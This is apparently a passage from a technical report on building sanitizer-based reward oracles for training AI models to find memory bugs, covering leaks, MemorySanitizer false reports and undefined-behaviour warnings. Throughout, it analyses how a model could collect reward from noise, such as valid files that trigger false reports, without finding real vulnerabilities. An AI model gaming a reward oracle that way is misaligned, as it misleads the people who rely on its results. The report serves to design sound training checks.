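    if (read_header(f, buf) != 0)
        return BAD_FILE;              /* buf is lost here */
    /* ... decode the picture ... */
    free(buf);
    return OK;
}
```

`read_header` detects the damage, the function returns `BAD_FILE`, and the only copy of the buffer's address is lost with the function's local variables. The harness returns zero, as it does for any file. libFuzzer counts one more allocation than frees on both the first and second runs, so it requests a scan, which reports a direct leak of 4,096 bytes. The oracle receives exit status 77, or 1 if only the scan at exit is active.

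The stack trace in the report shows where the program allocated the block, which may be far from where it lost the last pointer to it. In a project that wraps `malloc` in a helper function, the top project frame will be that helper for every leak. Two missing frees on different error paths can produce identical traces.

Leaks like this one are easy to trigger. A function that allocates a buffer and then makes ten checks has ten early exits, and the programmer has to free the buffer at each of them. Ordinary use rarely reaches those exits, so a missing `free` can go unnoticed for years, but a malformed file almost always reaches one. If the format starts with a fixed four-byte signature, a random file has about one chance in 4.3 billion of passing that check, so almost any random file triggers the leak. The overflow in input A is harder to trigger because the model needs a valid header and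 some understanding of how the parser sizes its rows.

Mature projects make the same mistake. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists a Linux video driver that returned early on an error path without releasing a buffer it had allocated earlier. PVS-Studio, which sells a code analyser, gives an example from LLVM's parser, which rejects an overlong name and returns without freeing the object it has just created.

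### Leaks from the harness

libFuzzer calls the harness function over and over in the same process, so the harness has to clean up after each call. If it creates a decoder object and never destroys it, nearly every input leaks, including valid ones. OpenSSL (2016) changed its fuzzing driver to free everything it had allocated, so that its developers could detect real leaks. In Mozilla's *leaks in native fuzzing interface with ASAN_OPTIONS=detect_leaks=1*, a user describes a Firefox image target that leaked 26,264 bytes in 414 objects, while some other targets ran cleanly. When leaks follow the target and not the input, the harness or the library's start-up code is the likely cause.

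The basic test is to run the harness on an ordinary valid file. If the same allocation trace appears, the leak doesn't depend on the model's input, and the oracle can discard the report.

That test fails if the harness cleans up after a successful call but not after an error. Suppose it creates an image object, calls the parser, and returns without freeing the object if the parser rejects the file. Only a damaged file then leaks the object, just as with input C, and the traces for both leaks lead into the library. An engineer has to read the library's documentation to find out whether the harness or the library must free the object after a failed call.

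### When a leak is a vulnerability

The report *memory leak* (He, 2021) describes a 1,088-byte leak in the JavaScript engine of WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari. Darin Adler, a developer, asked in response what would make a memory leak an exploitable security issue. The operating system takes back a process's memory when the process exits, so a leak in a command-line converter does no harm once the conversion is over. A leak does harm when the process keeps running to serve other people and its memory use grows each time an outsider repeats the request that triggers the leak.

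CVE-2021-1387 is a harmful memory leak in NX-OS, the operating system of Cisco's data-centre switches. NX-OS failed to release memory after receiving certain IPv6 packets. According to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a listing in a public vulnerability database, an attacker can exploit the leak over the network without an account or a user's help. Someone then has to restore the device manually.

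If each request loses *ℓ* bytes and the service has *M* bytes to spare, the service runs out after

*N* = *M* / *ℓ*

requests. The database entry gives no loss per packet for the Cisco flaw. If we assume a 2,048-byte buffer per packet and 512 MiB of memory for such buffers, *N* = 2²⁹ / 2¹¹ = 262,144 packets, which an attacker sending 1,000 a second would deliver in under four and a half minutes. The next table assumes that the image parser runs in a web service with 2 GiB to spare and that the attacker sends 100 requests a second.

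| Lost per request | Requests needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 33,554,432 | 3.9 days |
| 4,096 bytes (input C) | 524,288 | 87 minutes |
| 1 MiB | 2,048 | 20 seconds |

A nightly restart would deal with the 64-byte leak, which uses up about 550 MB a day at this rate, but it would not stop an attacker who used input C.

Security advisories are a poor guide to which leaks matter. In July 2026, GCVE listed a leak in the command-line tool of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, that occurs when the user passes invalid options. The leak wastes some memory in a short-lived process, and normally nobody notices.

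LeakSanitizer also misses some memory growth that does matter, because it looks only for unreachable memory. GCVE files a bug in HashiCorp Vault, a server that stores passwords and keys, under the same weakness as the Cisco flaw. Requests that trigger policy checks could make Vault use memory without limit. Vault is a Go program, and Go frees unreachable memory automatically, so Vault was probably still holding pointers to whatever piled up. A C program that kept adding entries to a global list would run out of memory in the same way, and LeakSanitizer would report nothing.

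### How OSS-Fuzz and ClusterFuzz treat leaks

OSS-Fuzz's *Bug fixing guidance* groups memory leaks with functional issues, which rank below security issues, such as heap overflows, and above timeouts and out-of-memory failures. Within that group, bugs that an untrusted user can easily trigger have the highest priority. The guidance also tells maintainers to judge severity against their own project's threat model, meaning who might attack the program and how.

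ClusterFuzz, the system that runs OSS-Fuzz's fuzzers and sorts their crashes, uses the crash type to determine severity. Its *Glossary* gives examples of types that may be security vulnerabilities and of other types, but neither list includes leaks. Chromium's *Reproducing Crashes from ClusterFuzz* gives sample AddressSanitizer options, similar to those ClusterFuzz uses, including `detect_leaks=0`, which stops a fuzzer from reporting leaks.

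Some vendors assign each finding a number that could serve as a reward weight. Code Intelligence's *List of possible Findings* gives 9.0 both to a global buffer overflow and to allocating memory beyond a set limit, although OSS-Fuzz ranks out-of-memory failures among the least urgent. It gives only 4.0 to a use-after-return, which ClusterFuzz lists among possible security vulnerabilities. A model trained with these weights would receive more than twice as much reward for a file that exhausts memory as for one that triggers a use-after-return.

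### Turning leak detection off

Setting `detect_leaks=0` in `ASAN_OPTIONS` is sensible for most reward builds. AddressSanitizer still detects overflows and uses of freed memory. The setting removes input C, the harness leaks and the failures caused by a ban on `ptrace`. It belongs in the environment of the oracle's own process because environment settings override defaults compiled into the program, as LLVM notes for LeakSanitizer's flags.

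Leaving leak detection on can also make the model lose reward for a real vulnerability. Developers would probably fix input A's overflow by adding an early return for files with too much row data. If they forgot to free the row buffer there, the repaired build would handle the file safely and then exit with a leak report. A differential test that compared exit codes would count both builds as crashing and reject the overflow.

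The drawback is that leaks like the Cisco one become false rejects. This is acceptable when the deployed program is a short-lived tool, or when the training set is meant to teach memory corruption. For a network service, leaks can have a separate task in which the model must find a request that exhausts the service's memory.

### A separate task with a repeated-request test

The oracle for this task measures growth and does not need a leak report:

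1. Start the service in an ordinary build and send it a few hundred valid requests, so that its caches fill up.
2. Record how many bytes of heap memory are in use. Send the model's request *n* times and record the figure again. The increase divided by *n* is the growth per request.
3. Send another *n* copies. The growth should continue at about the same rate.
4. Repeat the measurement with valid requests in a fresh process, and subtract their growth to get *ℓ*.
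5. Give the reward if an attacker could send *M* / *ℓ* requests before the next restart, at the rate the service accepts from outsiders.

With input C and *n* = 10,000, each batch adds about 41 MB. A parser that leaked a single 4,096-byte table on its first call would add nothing after the warm-up, although LeakSanitizer would report the leak. Growth like Vault's would pass the test without any report.

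An AddressSanitizer build complicates the measurement because the tool delays reusing freed blocks, so the process can grow without any leak. The build is still useful for finding the cause of a leak afterwards. LLVM documents `__lsan_do_recoverable_leak_check()`, which runs a leak scan on demand and lets the process continue, so an engineer can call it after a batch to see where the leaked blocks were allocated.

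A leak task takes more work to build than a crash task. Its author has to run a realistic service and justify the figures for spare memory, request rate and restart interval, because with a high enough request rate and no restarts, even a 64-byte leak would count as a success.

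## MemorySanitizer reports caused by uninstrumented code

Inputs B and C each reveal a mistake in the parser, even if it turns out to be harmless, but MemorySanitizer reports an error on input D even though the parser and the compression library it calls both handle the file correctly. This happens because only the parser contains MemorySanitizer's checking code. An oracle that accepts the report rewards the model for opening an ordinary compressed picture.

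### How MemorySanitizer follows uninitialised data

MemorySanitizer keeps one shadow bit for every bit of the program's memory. The shadow bit is 1 if the program has not given the memory bit a value, and 0 if it has. The allocator sets a block's whole shadow to ones when the program allocates or frees the block, except when the program allocates it with a function such as `calloc` that clears the memory.

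The compiler also has to follow values through calculations, so it gives each intermediate value a shadow of the same width. A load copies the shadow along with the data, and a store writes both back. The tool's developers at Google, Stepanov and Serebryany (2015), give rules for the other operations in their paper *MemorySanitizer*, including these, where A' is the shadow of A:

```
A = constant     A' = 0
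A = B xor C      A' = B' | C'
A = B + C        A' = B' | C'                      (approximate)
A = B & C        A' = (B' & C') | (B & C') | (B' & C)
```

Suppose B is a byte of flags and the program has set only the lower four bits, so B' is 0xF0. The program then masks B with the constant 0x0F, whose shadow is 0. All three terms of the last rule are 0, so the result counts as fully initialised, which is correct because the mask discards the unknown bits. The rule for addition ignores carries from an unknown bit into higher ones, but it never marks a sum as fully initialised if the sum contains an unknown bit.

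MemorySanitizer does not report the copying of uninitialised memory, because correct programs do it constantly. For example, a structure with a one-byte field and a four-byte field usually has three unused bytes between them, and the compiler may copy all eight bytes at once. *QMSan* (Marini, D'Elia and colleagues) counted 213 harmless machine-level reads of uninitialised memory in a single run of the Linux command `ls`.

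MemorySanitizer reports an uninitialised value only when it could change what the program does, which means when the program branches on it, uses it as an address or passes it to a system call. According to LLVM's current manual, it also reports uninitialised values that one function passes to another or returns, and uninitialised data passed to some C library functions.

### Input D, step by step

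The relevant code might look like this, with error checks left out:

```c
uint8_t *px = malloc(1000);                   /* 40 x 25 pixels */
size_t got = unpack(src, src_len, px, 1000);  /* system compression library */
for (int i = 0; i < 1000; i++)
    if (px[i] == 0) note_transparent(img, i);
```

`unpack` comes from a library that the Linux distribution compiled in the ordinary way. Input D holds exactly 1,000 pixels of compressed data.

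| Step | Contents of `px` | Shadow of `px` |
|---|---|---|
| `malloc` returns | leftover bytes | all ones |
| `unpack` writes 1,000 bytes | valid pixels | still all ones |
| the loop loads `px[0]` | valid pixels | all ones, copied to the loaded value |
| the `if` tests the value | valid pixels | ones, so the program prints a report and exits |

The mistake happens in the second row. An instrumented library would have cleared the shadow with every store, but this one has no code to do this. MemorySanitizer therefore cannot distinguish a byte that was never written from one written by uninstrumented code.

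Missing instrumentation does less harm with AddressSanitizer, which mostly just misses errors inside the uninstrumented library. Marini and colleagues stress this difference.

A truncated version of the same file declares 1,000 pixels but supplies only 600. `unpack` returns 600, the parser doesn't check this number, and the last 400 bytes of `px` keep whatever the heap held before. This is a real bug that could show one user parts of another user's picture. Yet the program stops at `px[0]` again and prints the same report as it does for the complete file, with the same functions and line numbers, so the oracle can't distinguish the two cases with this build.

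### Other writes that go unrecorded

The C library causes the same problem in almost every program, because distributions ship it uninstrumented. MemorySanitizer handles this with interceptors, replacement functions that call the original and then update the shadow to match. According to Marini and colleagues, MemorySanitizer has 106 interceptors of its own and shares 601 with LLVM's other sanitizers. A function without an interceptor can cause false reports. In January 2015, an accepted report on the MemorySanitizer Google Groups mailing list described this problem with `getlogin_r`, which writes the user's login name into a buffer. MemorySanitizer raised a false report when the program later called `strlen` on that name.

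The same list has an entry on false reports involving `std::stringstream`, part of the C++ standard library. That library causes more trouble than most because so much C++ code uses it. When its precompiled code builds a string, MemorySanitizer can treat the string as uninitialised the first time the program compares it with something.

Compression, graphics and cryptography libraries often contain hand-written assembly for speed, which the compiler doesn't instrument. When recompiling such a library with MemorySanitizer, the builder must also switch to the plain C versions of those routines, as OpenSSL's `no-asm` option does. Code that a program generates while it runs is even harder to instrument. For Chromium's MemorySanitizer build, developers had the JavaScript engine generate instructions for a different processor, AArch64, and ran them in an instrumented simulator.

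A project can also create the problem in its own source. LLVM has two attributes that exempt a function. `no_sanitize("memory")` turns off the checks but may keep the shadow up to date. `disable_sanitizer_instrumentation` removes all instrumentation, so the function's writes aren't recorded, and LLVM warns that this may cause false reports.

### What LLVM and OSS-Fuzz require

MemorySanitizer requires the whole program and its libraries to be instrumented, which is "very difficult to achieve" in full, according to LLVM's manual. The C library can stay uninstrumented because MemorySanitizer has interceptors for its functions. The C++ library must be instrumented, so developers usually compile LLVM's version, libc++, with MemorySanitizer and link against that. Inline assembly that writes to memory may have to be rewritten in C or C++.

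The amount of work varies greatly between projects. Stepanov and Serebryany call it trivial for the Clang and GCC compilers, which had no outside dependencies or hand-written assembly. Chromium needed instrumented builds of more than 50 Linux system libraries. Mozilla's documentation says that nobody is known to have attempted the equivalent for Firefox, and warns that the configuration it offers will cause false positives without instrumented libraries.

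OSS-Fuzz's *Setting up a new project* recommends MemorySanitizer but says it is off by default because uninstrumented system libraries are likely to cause false positives. An older copy of the guide tells maintainers to add "memory" to their project's sanitizers only after making sure that its dependencies are on the list of libraries OSS-Fuzz builds with instrumentation. A training environment that compiles OSS-Fuzz projects with MemorySanitizer regardless of this setting will include many projects whose maintainers never prepared them for it.

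### Telling a false report from a true one

The first check is to run a valid file from the project's own test suite. If it produces the same report as the model's input, the build is probably at fault. The build still needs to be investigated, because valid files can also trigger real uninitialised-memory bugs.

Origin tracking, enabled with `-fsanitize-memory-track-origins=2`, then shows where the program allocated the memory and where it copied the uninitialised value. According to LLVM, this adds a slowdown of 1.5 to 2 times on top of MemorySanitizer's usual threefold one. For input D, the report shows the `malloc` call and no copies. An engineer reads the code from that call to the failing branch and looks for calls that pass the buffer to outside code, in this case `unpack`. Listing the symbols of the library that contains `unpack` is a quick way to check whether it is instrumented,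 since an instrumented library refers to symbols that begin with `__msan_`.

The dependency-rebuild test settles most cases:

1. Compile the same version of the library with `-fsanitize=memory`, and turn off its assembly routines.
2. Link the harness against this copy and confirm that the program loads it.
3. Run the model's input again, along with the valid files.
4. If the report is gone, treat it as false. If it remains, repeat the search for any other uninstrumented code on the path before accepting it.

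The rebuild takes an engineer's time once per task, and every later rollout benefits.

Some libraries come without source code or won't compile under Clang. For these, the engineer can mark the buffer as initialized by calling `__msan_unpoison(px, got)` right after `unpack`. Marking all 1,000 bytes instead of only `got` bytes would silence the false report but also hide the bug in the truncated file.

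Marking has another weakness, because it treats the library's output as initialised even when the input is not. If the compressed data in `src` is partly uninitialised, so is the picture. Calling `__msan_check_mem_is_initialized(src, src_len)` before `unpack` reports any uninitialised byte in the input.

Memcheck, the memory checker in the Valgrind toolkit, can be used to check a MemorySanitizer report. It translates a program's machine code at run time, so it tracks the library's writes as well as the parser's. It needs a build without sanitizers and a small `main` function that passes one file to the harness. According to Stepanov and Serebryany, Memcheck typically slows a program about twentyfold, and compiling a trivial program with Clang took about 4.5 seconds under Valgrind instead of 17 milliseconds. This is far too slow for a fuzzer that runs millions of inputs, but an oracle can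 take a few seconds to check one submission.

*SoK* (2018), a survey of sanitizers, says that Memcheck both misses some uses of uninitialised memory and reports some legitimate ones, and that this is unavoidable for a tool that works on machine code. For example, an optimising compiler may evaluate B early in `A || B` even when A is true, and Memcheck may then report a use of B that the source code never makes. Chromium's developers got stable results from Memcheck only at the low optimisation level `-O1` with some further optimisations off. The survey says that MemorySanitizer has no false positives if the whole program is instrumented, so a fully rebuilt MemorySanitizer binary deserves more trust where the two tools disagree.

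For the two versions of the picture, the expected results are:

| Build | Complete file (input D) | Truncated file |
|---|---|---|
| Library uninstrumented | error at pixel 0 | error at pixel 0 |
| Library rebuilt with MemorySanitizer | no error | error at pixel 600 |
| First `got` bytes marked as initialised | no error | error at pixel 600 |
| All 1,000 bytes marked as initialised | no error | no error |
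| Ordinary build under Memcheck | no error | error at pixel 600 |

The true error occurs on the same source line as the false one, so an engineer who silenced the false report by adding the function to an ignore list would also miss the vulnerability.

QMSan is another option when rebuilding is impractical for a whole set of tasks. Marini and colleagues built it on the emulator QEMU, so it needs no recompilation. It first runs each input with a lightweight check that records suspicious reads, and repeats the run with full tracking only if it finds a suspicious read it hasn't already dismissed. In their tests, every violation it reported was genuine, and it ran about 1.55 times slower than MemorySanitizer.

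### What a true report can mean

Uninitialised memory usually holds what the program last stored there, which may be another user's data or bytes that an attacker sent in an earlier request. If the program sends those bytes out, it can leak the other user's data. If it uses them as a pointer or a length, the attacker may be able to choose the value by controlling what was stored there earlier. Marini and colleagues cite past bugs of this kind that allowed information disclosure, remote code execution and escape from a virtual machine to its host.

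*Hyperfuzzing* (2023) tested MemorySanitizer on four programs with known information leaks caused by memory mismanagement. MemorySanitizer found errors tied to the leak in two of them, including OpenSSL 1.0.1f, which has the Heartbleed bug that let strangers read a server's memory. The paper suggests that MemorySanitizer probably found the OpenSSL error much faster than the paper's own leak detector did, because many inputs that trigger the error don't read far enough to disclose anything.

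Other true reports describe bugs that matter little. QMSan found a use of an uninitialised authentication key in the archiver `rar`. The developer concluded that an attacker would still have to produce a valid code from the wrong data, which the bug made no easier. Of three later bugs in the same program, one was cosmetic, one could produce a corrupt archive, and one could be used for denial of service on Linux. A report that passes the rebuild test is therefore true, but the bug may not be security-relevant. A reward rule could give full reward when the uninitialised value reaches the program's output, an address or a size, and partial reward when it only makes the program take the wrong branch.

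MemorySanitizer can miss disclosure of uninitialized memory even when all the code is instrumented. Many parsers copy pixels without branching on their values, and a fuzzing harness normally discards the finished picture, so MemorySanitizer reports nothing for the truncated file. The harness should call `__msan_check_mem_is_initialized` on the finished picture, much as an example in LLVM's manual does just before sending a buffer over the network.

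A cruder check needs no instrumentation. The GNU C library's `glibc.malloc.perturb` setting fills new heap blocks with a chosen byte, so the oracle can decode the same file twice with different fill bytes. If the program is otherwise deterministic, any difference between the two pictures means that leftover heap memory is reaching the output. The last 400 pixels of the truncated file would change, while input D would produce the same picture both times.

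### How common are true and false reports?

There is no good published count of false reports from uninstrumented code. Marini and colleagues write that without instrumented libraries they saw "an astounding number of false positives" within minutes of fuzzing moderately complex programs, but they give no figure. *UBfuzz* (2024) says that in 66% of one set of reports about sanitizers, a sanitizer had flagged a correct execution as faulty. That figure covers several sanitizers and seems to concern defects in the tools, so it is little help in estimating how often a badly built task would produce noise.

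Marini and colleagues found that 210 of the 528 C and C++ projects in OSS-Fuzz, about 40%, supported MemorySanitizer. When OSS-Fuzz moved to a newer version of Ubuntu in 2021, its maintainers turned the tool off for 72 projects because of lasting compatibility problems with instrumented libraries.

Many MemorySanitizer reports are true. The tool helped expose more than 289 bugs in the supported projects over 18 months. In CyberGym, the benchmark built from OSS-Fuzz findings, uninitialised-value reports make up 19.0% of the 1,507 tasks, or about 286, and an author who dropped MemorySanitizer would lose nearly all of them. The share might be higher if more projects could use the tool. Marini and colleagues ran QMSan on ten heavily fuzzed OSS-Fuzz projects that lacked MemorySanitizer support and found 17 new bugs in eight of them.

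Few of those 286 tasks are likely to rest on false reports. Wang and colleagues reran each reference input on the program before and after the repair, and a false report from an uninstrumented library would normally appear both times. One could still get through if a maintainer silenced it by clearing the buffer before the library call, since the change would look like a repair. OSS-Fuzz bugs are also used for training. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on them with MemorySanitizer among its sanitizers, which required each crash to match a reference report.

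### Why the false reports are easy reward

Any valid compressed picture, including one from the project's test folder, can trigger the false report in input D, because the parser calls `unpack` and uses the result. To trigger the true report, the model has to notice that the parser ignores `got` and then build a file whose compressed data ends early but still passes the library's checks. An oracle that accepts every MemorySanitizer report gives both the same reward.

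Rerunning the input does not filter out these false reports. They depend on the shadow, which is determined by the instructions the program executes and not by the actual contents of memory, so ten runs of input D will normally produce ten identical reports. If anything, a reproducibility check favours this noise over real bugs that depend on timing.

Rewarding only distinct crashes doesn't solve the problem either, because each place where the parser examines decompressed data can produce a different stack trace, and the model can reach different places with greyscale, colour and animated pictures. A single real bug can also produce several distinct crashes. In the XML library libxml2, QMSan recorded 25 unique crashes beyond those that MemorySanitizer found. All of them involved a buffer with a copy of the input, and Marini and colleagues think that many may be related.

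A differential test rejects input D, because the repaired parser produces the same false report. But it also rejects the truncated file. Both builds stop at pixel 0, before reaching the 400 missing pixels, so the test can't detect that the repair worked. And when the task is to find unknown bugs, there is no repaired build to compare with. The practical safeguard is to run the project's valid sample files through the MemorySanitizer build before training, and not to use that build for rewards until an engineer has explained every report the files produce.

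## Undefined-behaviour warnings

UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer's report on input E is true, because the parser multiplies two numbers whose product doesn't fit in the result type. The LLVM project doesn't expect this tool to produce false positives, and advises anyone who thinks they have found one to look again. But a true report may describe a harmless event. The same warning on the same line can precede a wrong number in a window or a heap overflow, and the oracle can't distinguish the two cases from the warning alone.

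### What the compiler may assume

Some operations in C are undefined, meaning the C standard sets no rules for what a program does once it performs one. *Undefined Behavior in C and C++* (Ruohonen and Sierszecki, 2026) lists the permitted responses, which range from ignoring the situation, with unpredictable results, to ending the program. Most processors do something predictable with these operations. For example, a 32-bit multiplication normally keeps the low 32 bits of the product. But the compiler doesn't have to preserve that result, and it simplifies the code as if the program never performs an undefined operation.

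Suppose that the parser adds 16 bytes of padding to a signed length and checks for overflow like this:

```c
if (len + 16 < len) return BAD_FILE;
```

An optimising compiler may assume that signed addition never overflows, which makes the condition always false, and delete the line. The released parser then accepts the file that the check was supposed to reject. LLVM has an option that stops the sanitizer from reporting this common pattern, but according to its manual, the compiler may still optimise the check away. The compiler flag `-fwrapv` prevents this by making signed overflow wrap around.

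Using the sanitizer as an oracle causes two problems. First, the sanitizer must test whether each addition overflows, so the program's own overflow check usually survives in the instrumented build. That build may therefore print a warning and reject a file that the release build accepts. Second, the sanitizer reports signed overflow even when the project uses `-fwrapv`, so some warnings are about operations that are well defined in the deployed program.

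### A collection of separate checks

UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer is a set of about two dozen checks that a builder can turn on individually. They have little in common from an attacker's point of view.

| Check | What triggers it | Typical security consequence |
|---|---|---|
| `signed-integer-overflow` | a signed result that doesn't fit its type | none, or a wrong size, index or loop limit that leads to a memory error or a hang |
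| `shift` | shifting by a negative or too large amount, or shifting a negative number left | usually none for a negative number; a bad shift amount can give a wrong mask or size |
| `null` | using a null pointer | usually a crash, which matters where an outsider can stop a shared service |
| `alignment` | using a pointer whose address is not a suitable multiple | usually none on x86 processors; a crash on some others |
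| `array-bounds` | an index outside an array whose length the compiler knows | an out-of-bounds read or write |
| `function` | calling a function through a pointer of the wrong type | usually none; possible control of execution if an attacker changed the pointer |

The array check can find errors that AddressSanitizer misses. If the 256-entry palette from the assertion example is a field in a larger structure, a write to `palette[256]` lands in the next field. The program is allowed to use that memory, so AddressSanitizer reports nothing, but the array check compares the index with the declared length and prints a warning. The array check works only where the compiler can determine the length, so it can't replace AddressSanitizer for blocks whose size depends on the file.

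Several optional checks flag behaviour that the language defines. They cover unsigned overflow (which wraps around), conversions that lose part of a number or change its sign, and null values where the programmer has promised there will be none. Floating-point division by zero is undefined in the standard, but Clang defines the result as infinity or "not a number".

Checks for unsigned wraparound are noisy. In the loop `while (count--)`, an unsigned counter wraps every time the loop runs to the end, so almost any input would trigger the warning. LLVM provides options to ignore this pattern and a few others.

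Whether an operation is undefined is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. If the parser stored its dimensions in unsigned integers, the product in input E would wrap to the same value and could cause the same memory error, but the default checks would print nothing. Android therefore uses the unsigned check in its media server components to remove latent integer-overflow vulnerabilities.

### Continuing, exiting and trapping

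Nearly all of these checks let the program continue by default, so input E earned reward earlier from an oracle that ran a case-insensitive search for "error" but not from one that read the exit status. The two default checks that stop the program are `unreachable`, which detects reaching supposedly unreachable code, and `return`, which detects leaving a C++ function without returning a value. Both are missing from the list of recoverable checks in the compiler output that MaskRay prints.

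The same disagreement arose earlier in fuzzing. The mailing-list thread *Fuzzing with the UBSan* (Cherepanov and teor, 2015) discussed how to make a crash-based fuzzer notice these warnings. Cherepanov's solution was a small library that replaced every reporting function in the sanitizer with a failed assertion. In an environment that reuses this method, undefined-behaviour warnings look like assertion failures, and an oracle can recognise them only by the function name in the assertion message, which starts with `__ubsan_handle_`.

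Trap mode has the opposite problem for an oracle that reads text, because it prints no message to identify the check that failed. LLVM Project's *GSoC 2025* (2025) explains that the program executes a trap instruction instead of calling the library that prints reports. The exit status still shows a crash.

Making every warning fatal settles the disagreement, but the program then stops at the first warning. If a harmless shift comes before input E's multiplication, the run ends at the shift, and the model can't demonstrate the memory error that follows the multiplication.

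Stack traces are off by default in undefined-behaviour reports, so an oracle that looks for the top project frame must set `print_stacktrace=1`. The summary line may also contain only "undefined-behavior", whichever check failed. To distinguish an invalid shift from an array overrun, the oracle has to read the `runtime error:` line, or the builder has to compile in only the checks eligible for reward.

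### The flags OSS-Fuzz uses

OSS-Fuzz uses its own list of checks. A copy of its build file from about 2021, which Google hosts in an Android repository, enables 17 checks and makes 16 of them fatal. The list includes signed overflow, shifts, null pointers, array bounds and function types. It leaves out four of Clang's defaults: misalignment, pointer overflow, floating-point conversions that don't fit, and null arguments where a function forbids them.

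Only the unsigned wrap-around check is non-fatal. OSS-Fuzz uses it as extra guidance for the fuzzer, since an input that makes a number wrap may be worth mutating further. It hides the messages by setting `silence_unsigned_overflow=1` in the environment. A training environment that copied the compiler flags but not this setting would print a `runtime error:` line at every wrap, and an oracle searching for that text would reward ordinary arithmetic.

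The same copy makes floating-point division by zero fatal, although Clang defines the result. Anyone who reuses the configuration should read the current file and decide on each check separately.

Individual projects also enable additional checks. libxml2's build script turns on the whole `integer` group, which includes unsigned wrap-around and lossy conversions, and makes its errors fatal. Debian's *oss-fuzz.sh*, a copy of the script that fuzzes LLVM's C++ library, makes the program trap on unsigned wrap-around. The same operation can therefore crash one OSS-Fuzz target and go unreported in another.

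### Input E, worked twice

Let input E declare a width of 65,536 and a height of 65,537, with one byte per pixel and two full rows of data. The parser calculates the number of pixels as a signed 32-bit integer:

```c
int w = read_i32(f), h = read_i32(f);
int n = w * h;
```

The true product is 4,295,032,832, which is 2³² + 65,536. A signed 32-bit integer can hold at most 2,147,483,647, so the sanitizer reports that 65536 * 65537 cannot be represented in type `int`. If the program continues, `n` will normally hold the low 32 bits of the product, which equal 65,536.

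In the display version of the parser, this number goes into an information window:

```c
img->pixel_count = n;         /* shown to the user */
uint8_t *row = malloc(w);     /* one row at a time */
```

The window shows 65,536 pixels instead of about 4.3 billion. This is a real bug, but an attacker gains nothing from it because the parser reads each row into a buffer of the right size, without corrupting memory.

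In the allocation version, the parser uses the number to reserve space for the whole picture:

```c
uint8_t *px = malloc(n);
for (int y = 0; y < h && more_data(f); y++)
    read_row(f, px + (size_t)y * w, w);
```

The buffer has room for one row, so the second row starts at `px + 65536`, the first byte past the end. The parser then overwrites whatever follows on the heap with 65,536 bytes that the file's creator chose.

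These are the results we would expect from different builds:

| Build | Display version | Allocation version |
|---|---|---|
| UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, default | warning, exit status 0 | warning, then an unreported overflow that may or may not crash |
| UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, fatal | warning, exit status 1 | warning, exit status 1 |
| AddressSanitizer alone | exit status 0 | heap-buffer-overflow, exit status 1 |
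| Both, warnings not fatal | warning, exit status 0 | warning, then heap-buffer-overflow, exit status 1 |

When warnings are fatal, as in the OSS-Fuzz configuration, the two versions give the same result. A build with both sanitizers distinguishes the two versions in a single run. FFmpeg's *configure* build script compiles the project for fuzzing with both sanitizers, so the combination is practical for a large C library.

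*RootSink* (2026) calls the bad access that a sanitizer reports the *sink*, and the earlier mistake that makes it possible the *root cause*. In the allocation version, AddressSanitizer reports the sink in `read_row`, while UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer reports the unchecked multiplication that caused it. The two reports have different types and may have different top project frames. Xiaomi's reward rule, which requires both the type and the frame to match a reference report, would treat them as different bugs.

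### Telling the two versions apart

An engineer can separate the cases as follows:

1. Find out which check produced the warning, and whether the release build defines the operation, for instance through `-fwrapv`.
2. Run the input on a build with both sanitizers and leave the warnings non-fatal. Record any memory error after the warning.
3. Run it again under AddressSanitizer alone, with the release build's optimisation level and other flags. This covers cases where UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer changed the program's path, such as the deleted length check.
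4. Trace the value from the warning to every place that uses it. Uses as an allocation size, a copy length, an array index or a loop limit deserve the most attention, along with comparisons that decide whether the program accepts the input.
5. If the value reaches such a place without causing an error, change the input to suit and repeat the runs.

The last step matters because the input may be too small to do damage. If input E contained only one row of data, the allocation version would fill its buffer exactly and stop, and every build would give the same result as it does for the display version. A fuzzer that treats warnings as fatal could easily produce such an input, because it saves a file as soon as the file triggers the multiplication, which doesn't require a second row.

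The size of the wrapped number matters too. A picture of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels also overflows, but its product wraps to −1,794,967,296. Passing that to `malloc` requests about 18 quintillion bytes. An ordinary allocator returns a null pointer, and a parser that checks for one then rejects the file. AddressSanitizer instead stops the program by default with an allocation-size-too-big error, which a poorly designed oracle would count as a memory error. Setting `allocator_may_return_null=1` makes AddressSanitizer return a null pointer, so the oracle can test how the parser handles it.

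Some harmful integer overflows cause no memory error. In a post on Oracle's blog, Meirowitz gives an example in which a loop counter overflows to a negative value, so the loop never ends. In a server that handles untrusted requests, this could tie up a processor indefinitely. AddressSanitizer would not report it, so the oracle would need a time limit and a description of the deployed service.

As with assertions, an engineer needs to trace the value only once per warning location, but the result holds only for the version of the code they traced. If a later release of the parser used `pixel_count` to size a thumbnail, the display version would have the same vulnerability as the allocation version.

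### How common the warnings are, and what maintainers do about them

Ruohonen and Sierszecki recompiled a desktop Linux system with GCC's undefined-behaviour sanitizer and carried out 59 everyday tasks, such as opening a text editor or playing a video. They got at least one warning in 36 tasks and 10,914 unique warnings in total. A naive crash oracle would have given a reward in about 61% of the tasks, even though no one was trying to trigger bugs. For example, opening a settings file in the editor `joe` produced a warning about shifting −32 to the left.

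The total overstates how widespread the problem is, because one library from the Mesa graphics project produced about 98% of the warnings. Most warnings concerned C++ objects whose internal type pointer didn't match the expected type. Signed overflow was rare. Two tasks, one in a multimedia library and one in Ghostscript's library, produced warnings that could indicate buffer overflows. The study didn't investigate which warnings were genuine or harmful, so its results don't show what share of them a reward rule should accept.

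FFmpeg, a widely used audio and video library, routinely fixes these findings. Many of its commit messages quote a signed-overflow warning and credit OSS-Fuzz with finding it. Often the fix is just to do the same calculation with unsigned numbers, so that the result wraps legally. FFmpeg even has an integer type, `SUINT`, that is unsigned in production but signed in a special checking build so that the sanitizer can report overflows.

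A fix like this doesn't show that the overflow was dangerous, but it removes the warning, so a differential test that treats warnings as crashes would accept the input. The test would also accept the display version of input E, where the developer might only widen `n` to 64 bits. Unlike false MemorySanitizer reports, harmless undefined behaviour therefore passes a differential test once a maintainer has fixed it.

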